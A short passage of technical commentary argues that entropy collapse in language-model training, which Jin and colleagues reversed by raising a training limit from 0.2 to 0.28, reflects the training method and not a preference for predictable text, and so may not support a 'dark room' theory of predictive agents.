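Jin and colleagues reversed the collapse of entropy by raising one training limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which suggests that the training method caused the collapse, not a preference for predictable text. The collapse therefore may not support the theory, even though a model with little variety can predict its own output very well, like an agent that has settled into a dark room.
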